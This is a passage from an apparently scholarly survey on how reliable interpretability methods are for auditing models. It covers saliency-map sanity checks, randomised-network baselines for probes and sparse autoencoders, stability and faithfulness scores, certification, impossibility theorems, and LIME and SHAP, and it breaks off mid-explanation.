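Methods that multiply by the input can produce similar maps for a trained and a random network because the multiplication carries the input's own patterns into the map. In an image of a handwritten digit, for example, the black background has a value of zero, so the map is zero there whatever the weights are, and the digit stands out. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this effect and also found that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

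Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, provide another route. They slide one small filter over the whole picture. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with a single filter, and a version with one row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Let the filter have two weights, $w_0$ and $w_1$, and let the output be

$$l(x) = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(w_0 x_i + w_1 x_{i+1}), \qquad \frac{\partial l}{\partial x_j} = a_j w_0 + a_{j-1} w_1,$$

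where $a_i$ is 1 if the ReLU at position $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. In a uniform stretch of the picture, all the ReLUs are in the same state and the slope is the same everywhere. It can differ only where the brightness changes.

A filter with weights −2 and 1, followed by a ReLU, slides across the pixels 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5. The ReLU is on only at the step from 1 to 5, so the gradient is 0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0. With weights of −3 and 1, the gradient is 0, 0, −3, 1, 0, 0. Both gradients mark the edge, although neither filter was trained. Some filters miss the edge, such as one with weights of 2 and 1, but a real network has many filters.

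A classical edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps and found that those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar. A dog in a photograph usually has clear edges, so such a map outlines the dog and looks right.

### The dispute over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome depends on the task. A standard picture of a digit contains nothing else, so a map that highlights the digit is correct for the trained network, and a random network may also respond mainly to the digit. The two maps then agree even though the method is not at fault.

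They therefore built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, many pictures contained a rectangle or circle as well as a digit. One network learned to identify the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only the espresso determining the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for random networks looked different. Plain gradients did equally well.

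Guided Backpropagation's maps therefore do depend on the network in some cases, although Yona and Greenfeld judged this by eye from example maps. This defence is of limited use to an auditor, because on ordinary pictures the map highlights the digit whether or not the network has learned anything. The map therefore gives no evidence that the network uses the digit, even if it does. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that if both methods pass on a suitable task, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

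Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction. Guided Backpropagation does badly when the weights are randomised, yet it clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on a test of faithfulness. For that test they replaced patches of a picture with a blurred copy and checked whether the patches with high scores were the ones that affected the output. They blame the randomisation test, partly because of how it measures similarity. For two patches $A$ and $B$ of the maps, SSIM contains the factor

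$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the similarity is close to its minimum, which counts as the best result. A tool that printed random dots would pass. Gradients in ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so some of their success on the test may have nothing to do with the weights.

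They also object to the order of randomisation, because starting from the output end leaves the lower layers intact. If $\phi$ is the intact part and $g$ the random part, the network computes $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not respond to the flat surface of a lake, no choice of $g$ can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map must be dark there both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged, Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after they randomised a layer were still clearly correlated.

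Both complaints are sound, but neither explains why Guided Backpropagation failed the randomization test. Noise makes maps change too easily, whereas Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed. The order in which layers are randomized no longer matters once every layer is random, and the method's maps were still the same at that point. The faithfulness result isn't decisive either, because blurring a patch removes its edges, so a map of edges would plausibly do well on that test whichever network it came from. The complaints do count against using the randomization test to rank methods, or as the main reason to choose one, which is what Binder and colleagues warn against.

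Developers can also adjust a method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the labels compete by using the gradients for every label instead of only the chosen one, and sets pixels that seem irrelevant to zero. Gradient × input passed with these changes, but the paper claims only that the maps "possibly" improved.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test instead. One version uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs no similarity measure. These changes address both technical complaints but not the choice of task.

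### Dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain where the signal seemed to track the people's emotions. They deliberately used a common analysis that tests many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places each have a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, about 500 will.

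Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem, and not only with saliency maps. A random network contains no learned mechanism, so if the usual analysis finds one, the analysis is at fault. They collect published cases of this for probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal steps to those of a simple algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that existing causal abstraction methods can in general produce explanations of random networks.

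In their own experiments, they trained probes to read the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews off the activations of BERT, an early language model, and of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of the real model, but on no layer did they do significantly better than on the random copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, they did better on BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers. The sentiment probes probably work on the random copies because activations still carry information about the words in a sentence after passing through random layers, so a probe can detect a word like "awful" without using anything BERT learned.

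A third experiment found a real effect, but a smaller one than a comparison with guessing suggests. The probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, a task that Gurnee and Tegmark had used to look for a "world model" inside language models. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in location that the probe predicts. For the word codes that enter Pythia-160m, a small language model, it was about 0.45. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the end. Trained layers kept it slightly higher from early on, and by the final layers the difference from the random copies was far too large to be due to chance. The model adds geographical structure, but much of what the probe finds was already in the word codes.

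### Readable features from random transformers

Each feature that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds comes with a label that a person can read. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and copies whose weights they had replaced with noise of the same mean and variance. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh noise in place of every word, so that no word was represented consistently.

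Another language model, with 70 billion parameters, then labeled 100 features per SAE. Given texts with certain words marked, it used each label to judge which marks were correct. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions scored relatively poorly at the smallest model size and caught up as size increased.

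One feature from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Its label began with nouns for people who train others. The label described a concept rather than the word the feature had detected, but it can still score well because the word usually fits the label.

Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differ in how many distinct words each feature responds to. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to more words, as features for abstract concepts would, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score isn't evidence that SAEs find something real in trained models.

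In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the tool and left the model unchanged. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which stores the direction in the model's activations that each feature represents. The researchers fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

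| Measure | SAE with random parts | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of the labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These gaps are small, but one of the three random versions was only partly random. In that version, which matched ordinary SAEs on interpretability, each direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. It could therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this version can learn a lot.

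Their test on artificial data avoids this difficulty because they built the data from 3,200 known features. When the features differed realistically in how often they occurred, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, the design Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%. Rare features probably matter more to an auditor, since ordinary testing would reveal a hidden behaviour that appeared often.

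### Running the test in an audit

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, give it a margin of error, and compare it with explicit alternatives. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot internally represents whether a user is a child, and its evidence is a probe that is right 81% of the time. An auditor could check the claim as follows.

1. Choose a number that expresses the claim, here the probe's accuracy on users it was not trained on.
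2. Decide what the random networks should keep. If all the weights are random, the test asks whether training matters at all. If the word codes stay and only the layers are random, it asks whether the layers add anything.
3. Run the whole analysis on each random network, including any search for the best layer or settings.
4. Count how many random networks do at least as well as the real one. With $B$ random networks, the p-value is

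$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number that score at least as high as the real model}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 out of 100 random networks reach the trained model's 81%, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The auditor should also report the size of the gap. If the random networks average 74%, the trained model scores 31 points above a coin toss but only 7 points above the average random network.

The 1 in the formula counts the real model as one of the draws, and it limits how small the p-value can get. With twenty random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. That is enough for a single test at the usual 5% level, but not for a search across layers. With twelve layers and an independent test on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The standard correction divides 5% by twelve, which requires at least 239 random networks. The auditor can use fewer by taking the best layer of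 every network, real or random, and comparing those.

These tests don't require training a new model, and shuffling the labels or randomising a single block takes very little compute. But the auditor needs the weights, or has to trust the company to run the tests.

Saliency maps need a different comparison, in which the auditor scores every map by how well it matches the actual effects of changing the real network's input. Only the real network's own gradient then predicts those effects. An edge detector fails because it gives the same map for every network, and random dots will usually fail too. Méloux and colleagues suggest scoring each map on its own network instead. But a linear model's gradient matches the effects perfectly even when the model is random, so every network would tie, the p-value would be 1, and a perfect tool would fail.

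### What a pass leaves open

Distinguishing a trained network from a random one is an easy test. In the invented example of 1,000 trained models, 100 of which have a flaw, a tool could distinguish every model from a random network and still be unable to distinguish the flawed models from the sound ones. To test whether it can, the auditor has to compare models that differ only in the flaw. Failing the easier test isn't conclusive either. The sentiment probes may have failed because 1,000 sentences are too few to show a modest difference.

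Even a tool that responds to the right differences may not lead to a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe an explanation $e$ as a simplified stand-in for the model and ask how well it answers questions about the model. Its average error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{model's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. A question $q$ might be "what is the output for this input?" or "what would the output be if this activation were 1?" The explanation is *identifiable* if exactly one candidate has the lowest error.

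Their smallest example has an input of 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ that both copy it, and an output that is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit that keeps only some of the nodes sets the others to 0. The table gives the outputs. In the last two columns, the input is 0 and the auditor forces one node to 1.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | $A$ forced to 1 | $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
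| Circuit with $A$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with $B$ only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits are perfect. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because $A$ and $B$ are equally small. Only the forced values show that the model uses both.

In an audit, this ambiguity lets the company choose which circuit to submit. Suppose $A$ reads a loan applicant's income, $B$ reads the postcode, and the two always agree in the test data. The company could submit the income circuit, and the usual check, which switches off everything outside the circuit, would confirm it.

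*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an earlier paper by Méloux and others, found the same ambiguity in trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network.

Asking more questions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. The questions to ask are obvious in the example, but in a large network the backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them. Méloux and colleagues therefore want reports to include every explanation that still fits. The lender would then have to file both the income and postcode circuits.

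## Measures and guarantees of a stable explanation

Researchers have proposed dozens of numerical scores that an auditor could use to decide whether to accept an explanation. Some measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and others measure how well it predicts the model's behaviour. Researchers have also proposed certificates, which are proofs that an explanation cannot change by more than a stated amount.

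### Scores for stability and faithfulness

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the first formal score for stability. If $E(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$, their *local Lipschitz estimate* is

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le \epsilon} \frac{\|E(x)-E(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, among all inputs within a distance $\epsilon$. Nobody can try them all, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched with 200 trial inputs, or 40 for slow methods. Such a search can only underestimate the maximum, so a low score may just mean that the search was poor. In one of their examples, a classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and a nearly identical copy 0.7307, yet the two saliency maps were very different.

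They also tested two widely used black-box methods. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs around the input. SHAP adds the inputs in many different orders and averages how much each one changes the output. Black-box methods were generally less stable than gradients.

Yeh and colleagues drop the division and call the result *max-sensitivity*:

$$\text{SENS}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|E(x')-E(x)\|.$$

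Both scores depend heavily on the radius. The gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ flips from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ where the inputs are equal, and the point $(1.00,\ 0.99)$ is 0.007 away from that border. With a radius of 0.005, both scores are zero. With a radius of 0.01, max-sensitivity is 1.41 and the Lipschitz estimate is 200. A company that chooses the radius can therefore strongly influence the result.

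A separate score for faithfulness, *infidelity*, tests whether the explanation predicts what the model does. Someone subtracts a random change $I$ from the input. According to the explanation, the output should fall by $I^\top E(x)$, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\text{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top E(x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The choice of $I$ matters for infidelity as much as the radius does for stability. Suppose the test lowers one of the two inputs of the max function, picked at random, by 0.005. At $(1.00,\ 0.99)$ the gradient predicts the output exactly, so its infidelity is zero. If the test lowers an input by 0.1 instead, the gradient predicts that lowering $x_1$ reduces the output by 0.1, but the output falls by only 0.01 because $x_2$ is now the larger input. The gradient's infidelity is then 0.0041, while a map that splits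 the importance evenly has an infidelity of 0.0021.

Yeh and colleagues checked whether explanations with low infidelity help people. They put a picture of a bird or frog next to a caption and trained one network that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people then had to tell from an explanation which half the network used. With three standard methods they were right 47–53% of the time, no better than guessing. With the map that minimised infidelity they were right 88% of the time. But the infidelity test behind that map removed exactly the left or right half of the image, so the map directly showed what the people had to identify.

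### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, tried to keep real changes in the model from counting against the tool, including internal changes that leave the label the same. Their *relative stability* scores have the form

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{E(x)-E(x')}{E(x)}\right\|}{\max(D,\ \epsilon_{\min})},$$

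where $x'$ ranges over small changes that keep the label, the division inside the norm goes entry by entry, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. There are three choices for $D$:

| Score | $D$ |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | $\left\lVert (x-x')/x \right\rVert$ |
| Relative representation stability | $\left\lVert (h(x)-h(x'))/h(x) \right\rVert$, with $h$ the activations of one layer |
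| Relative output stability | $\left\lVert f(x)-f(x') \right\rVert$, using the scores before the network turns them into percentages |

A high score means an unstable explanation. In the max example, the gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ between $(1.00,\ 0.99)$ and $(0.99,\ 1.00)$. The percentage change is undefined because one entry of the gradient is zero, so this calculation uses the plain change of 1.41 instead. The output is 1.00 at both points, so $D$ is zero and the output-relative score is 1.41 divided by the floor $\epsilon_{\min}$. That gives 1,410 if the floor is 0.001 and 14,100 if it is 0.0001. An auditor who took this score as a measure of the tool's own instability would reject a tool that had reported both gradients correctly.

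The representation-relative score does better here. A network can compute the max function as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The number that enters the ReLU goes from 0.01 to −0.01, a relative change of 2, and the score is only 0.7. But a faulty tool can also score low. If the same layer contains an activation that the next layer ignores, and it rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the relative change is 99 and the score falls to 0.014. A tool whose map had changed by the same amount for no good reason would get the same low score.

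These ratios compare the sizes of two changes, but they can't show that one caused the other. To find out whether the model or the tool is responsible, an auditor has to check each explanation against the model at the input it explains. For the max function this takes six evaluations. At each of the two points, the auditor computes the output, then recomputes it after raising each input separately by 0.001. Only $x_1$ affects the output at the first point and only $x_2$ at the second, so both maps are right and the change comes from the model. If one of the maps had failed this check, the tool would be at fault even if its maps were perfectly stable.

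Agarwal and colleagues compared seven explanation methods on records of borrowers, defendants and census respondents. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average by the scores that take the model into account, but it came last for fidelity in the comparison by Kiourti and colleagues.

A stability score depends on the explanation method as well as the model. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three chest X-ray classifiers that were all nearly perfect on the test data. With one saliency method, LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps. With a similar method, Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3's score fell by 17.3% and DenseNet201's maps were the most stable. A company could submit whichever method makes its model look best, so Elangovan and Ting want regulatory filings to name the method used and report scores from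 several.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and suggest that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs an exact trace of how inputs lead to outputs, including the unstable parts, while someone using the model to learn about the world needs the parts that hold across similar cases. An auditor usually has the debugger's purpose, because an audit examines a claim about the model.

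### What a certificate guarantees

A score from a search can't rule out a worse case that a better search would find. A certificate instead proves a limit on how much the explanation can change, usually by *randomised smoothing*, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture, as SmoothGrad does. If someone changes the picture slightly, the old and new clouds of noisy copies mostly overlap, so the averages can't differ much. According to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), the bound for SmoothGrad gets tighter as the noise increases and looser as the model's gradients grow, and it does not depend on the number of pixels.

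Such bounds can still be too weak to use. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) obtained only vacuous certificates for two variants of SmoothGrad. It got usable ones for ImageNet pictures by first simplifying each noisy map, with a one for every pixel in the top tenth, say, and a zero for the rest. The average is then a vote, in which $p$ is the share of noisy copies that place a pixel in the top tenth. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a standard result says that the pixel keeps its majority as long as the change to the picture has a Euclidean length below

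$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended certification to individual pixels and to any explanation method, even one the auditor can only run and not inspect. They tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers.

The certified changes are small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ and a pixel that wins 90% of the votes, $R$ is 0.32. On a 224 by 224 colour picture, a change of that length could alter about 6,700 of the 150,528 colour values by one brightness level each. The perturbations in the 2017 stress test could move every value by 8 levels, giving a length of up to 12.2, about 38 times $R$.

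More computation helps only a little. If 1,000 noisy copies all agree, an auditor can be 99.9% sure that $p$ is at least 0.993, which raises $R$ to 0.62 but requires computing 1,000 maps for one picture. The radius grows in proportion to the noise's standard deviation, but reaching 12.2 with 1,000 copies would require a standard deviation about five times the full range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise anything in such a picture.

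The certificate covers the averaged map of one fixed model at one noise level, not the ordinary map, and it doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. An edge detector's map could also be certified, because the certificate doesn't test whether a map is faithful to the network. Averaging does not have to make a map worse. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) measured how well integrated gradients locate the right object on 5,000 ImageNet examples, and reported a score of 0.402 without smoothing and 0.409 with it. That score doesn't measure whether the map locates what the network used.

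*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "stability" for a different property. It keeps the explanation fixed and varies how much of the image the model sees. The explanation is a set of image patches, typically 49 out of 196, and the rest are masked. In one example, the network classified the image as "loggerhead sea turtle" from the patches LIME selected, but as "coral reef" after three more patches were added. The *stability rate* $\tau_r$ is the fraction of all possible additions of at most $r$ patches that leave the classification unchanged.

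An auditor can estimate this rate by trying random additions. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to try

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

of them. An error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 runs, for a model and picture of any size. An older method guaranteed that no addition of up to $r$ patches would change the answer, but only for a smoothed classifier that averages over randomly masked pictures. If each patch stays visible with probability $\lambda$, that guarantee reaches at most $1/(2\lambda)$ patches. Reaching two patches means hiding three quarters of the picture on average, which costs a lot of accuracy.

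The newer guarantee takes less computation because it covers an average, which can hide a serious exception. Suppose one patch changes the answer whenever it is added and no other patch does. There are 529,544 ways to add up to three of the 147 remaining patches, and 10,732 of them include that patch. The stability rate is 98%, even though anyone who knows the patch can change the answer every time. The definition also compares masked pictures only with each other, so an explanation that leads the network to a wrong answer can still have a rate of 100%.

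Two proposals from 2026 certify other properties. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search for a circuit with randomly chosen examples deleted, and abstains on components where the results are unclear. This guarantees that the circuit stays the same if someone edits a limited number of the examples. The guarantee does not cover changes to the software's settings, which caused the disagreements Mahale measured. The paper warns that readers could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model.

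*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) includes faithfulness in the certificate. It uses *conformal prediction*, which measures a quantity on test cases and sets a limit that new cases of the same kind will rarely cross. The certificate states a minimum faithfulness and a maximum instability. This is closer to what an auditor needs, but the certificate has every weakness of the faithfulness measure, and its guarantee no longer holds if the audited company can pick unusual cases.

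| Certificate | What may change | What stays fixed | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel votes (Anani and colleagues) | The picture, up to length $R$ | Model, noise level | Whether a pixel counts as important in the averaged map |
| Stability rate (Jin and colleagues) | Visible patches, added at random | Model, picture, explanation | How often the answer stays the same |
| *Certified Circuits* | The examples used in the search | Model, search method | Which components belong to the circuit |
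| Conformal limits | New cases of the same kind | Model, explanation method | Minimum faithfulness, maximum instability |

### When stability costs faithfulness

When Yeh and colleagues smoothed gradients on handwritten digits, max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. By their theorem, both should improve when the model's output varies much less across the smoothed region than the explanation's predictions do. Otherwise, stability and faithfulness can conflict. On ImageNet, the map with the lowest infidelity in their comparison, 0.04, was also the least stable, with a sensitivity of 1.33. Integrated gradients had an infidelity of 0.24 and a sensitivity of 0.93. Subhash and colleagues' survey also cites evidence that averaging explanations over a region can make them far less faithful.

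*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the real tension is between faithfulness at one point and faithfulness averaged over its neighbourhood. The max function example fits this claim, since the gradient was perfect for changes of 0.005 but worse than an even split for changes of 0.1. A report that uses a smoothed map should therefore state the size of the region the map averages over.

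*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones, because findings that hold up across different interpretations are more likely to reflect the model. This is reasonable if the interpretations can be wrong in different ways, but not if they all make the same error, such as tracing the edges in the input image.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no single attribution method can in general be both robust and useful for showing people how to change a decision. Suppose a model with one input outputs yes at 0 or below and at 2 or above, and a person can move by at most 1. Someone at 0.9 has to go down and someone at 1.1 has to go up, so the attribution must be negative for the first person and positive for the second. If it changes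 smoothly, it must be zero at 1, even though a person there could succeed by moving in either direction. One way out is to return several attributions, so that the person at 1 sees both options.

### Why a score can fail to identify the model's behaviour

The best-known impossibility theorem covers feature attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*, and it doesn't involve stability. It comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024). A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some reference data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on that input's own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

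Two models with a single input illustrate the problem. Let the reference point be 0 and the case being explained be 1. Model A is $x/2$. Model B rises with a slope of 1 until $x = 0.75$, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the reference point and 0.5 at the case, so completeness requires a score of 0.5 for both. But near the case, raising the input raises A's output and lowers B's. The plain gradient distinguishes the models because it is 0.5 for A and −1 for B.

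The theorem generalises this. An auditor wants to know whether a model behaves in one way or another near a given case, for example whether it responds to an input, and has only the method's score to go on. *Sensitivity* is the chance of detecting a response in the worst case among models that respond, and *specificity* is the chance of correctly finding none in the worst case among models that don't. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

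$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves 50% on both, which is already the limit.

The proof assumes that the reference data lie at least partly outside the small region the auditor is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the region and follow straight lines outside it, which reasonably large ReLU networks can do. Under these assumptions, some model always gives the same score and the opposite answer. Linear models violate the second assumption, and their scores are right.

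The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show whether training tends to produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results are less damaging than they seem, because the tests covered single pixels and an auditor would normally ask about a whole region.

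More recent evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features found by sparse autoencoders, then changed each feature inside the model to measure its effect. With a linear classifier, SHAP's scores correlated weakly with the size of each feature's effect on the output (0.26) but not with its direction (−0.05). The classifier's own weights, which take no special method to compute, correlated better with direction (0.41).

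### Replies to the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that auditors define a precise question and then test the model directly. For example, an auditor can check whether a model ignores a watermark by changing the watermark many times and watching the output. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test ten pixels jointly, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detection. Their example assumes that the model's output never changes faster than its input, that the pixels are changed by 5%, and that the output changes by at least 1% in response. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels. One pixel takes about five evaluations, and at the same rate of growth, twenty pixels would take about 200 million. Direct testing can therefore check a specific suspicion, but it can't search a whole picture for an unknown problem.

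Other papers change the explanation. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive, keeps linearity, and builds explanations up from very simple functions whose correct explanation is clear. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and scores groups of features instead. Grouping would also make the explanation stable in the max example, because the two entries of the gradient add up to 1 at both points. But a score for the pair no longer shows which of the two inputs matters.

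Another option is to change how the model is trained. Researchers often test a score by blanking out part of an input, but the result may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore calls an explanation faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions that the model was trained to handle. A developer can plan for this training, but an outside auditor can't add it to a finished model.

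A different theorem does involve stability, meaning that the explanation stays the same after retraining. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider two inputs that carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies more on the first input, and another run may produce one that relies more on the second. No ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete, because a faithful ranking must put a different input on top for each model, a stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking (here meaning one without ties) must put one of the inputs on top. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. They mistakenly describe the result of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

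The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their SHAP scores, and report a tie where two inputs are interchangeable. This suits someone who wants to know what the data support. It can mislead an audit of one deployed model, because that model may rely almost entirely on one of the two inputs while the average shows a tie. The changes in ranking from one retraining to the next are inherited fragility, and each ranking may correctly describe its own model.

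No theorem settles which measure of faithfulness an audit should use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the choice has to be justified by what the explanation is about, what the rules require it to disclose, and what purpose the disclosure serves. Its example is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling applicants why they were refused. The paper reconstructs the faithfulness test that would select the same reasons as this procedure, then examines whether the setting justifies that test.

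## Feature-importance reports on lending and clinical models

Most prediction models in lending and medicine take one row of a table as input, such as an applicant's income, debts and age, or a patient's symptoms and blood pressure. The usual explanation of a single decision is a short list of these inputs, or *features*, with a number for how much each one mattered. LIME and SHAP, the two black-box methods from the stability tests above, are the best-known tools for producing such lists. They query the model on altered versions of the case. Many of these versions describe people who could hardly exist, and the list depends partly on the model's outputs for them.

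### How LIME and SHAP compute their numbers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. It explains a decision in four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case by randomly changing or removing features.
2. It runs the model $f$ on every copy $z$.
3. It gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original case $x$, $\pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$.
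4. It fits a linear formula $g$, with a limited number of features, that makes $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$ as small as possible.

The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation, and the width $\sigma$ sets how large a neighbourhood they describe.

LIME can reveal flaws that ordinary testing misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of the examples containing it were about atheism.

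*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a patient with a low predicted risk of heart disease. LIME gave −0.13 for the absence of chest pain during exercise, −0.02 for the type of chest pain and +0.19 for a flat segment in the heart trace. These three numbers add up to a small increase in risk, despite the low prediction. LIME's numbers don't have to add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and they can change for the same patient when LIME generates a new random set of altered copies of the patient's data.

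SHAP's numbers do add up. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The calculation starts with no known features, where the best guess is the model's average output, and reveals the features one at a time. A feature's score is the change in the expected output when it is revealed, averaged over every possible order:

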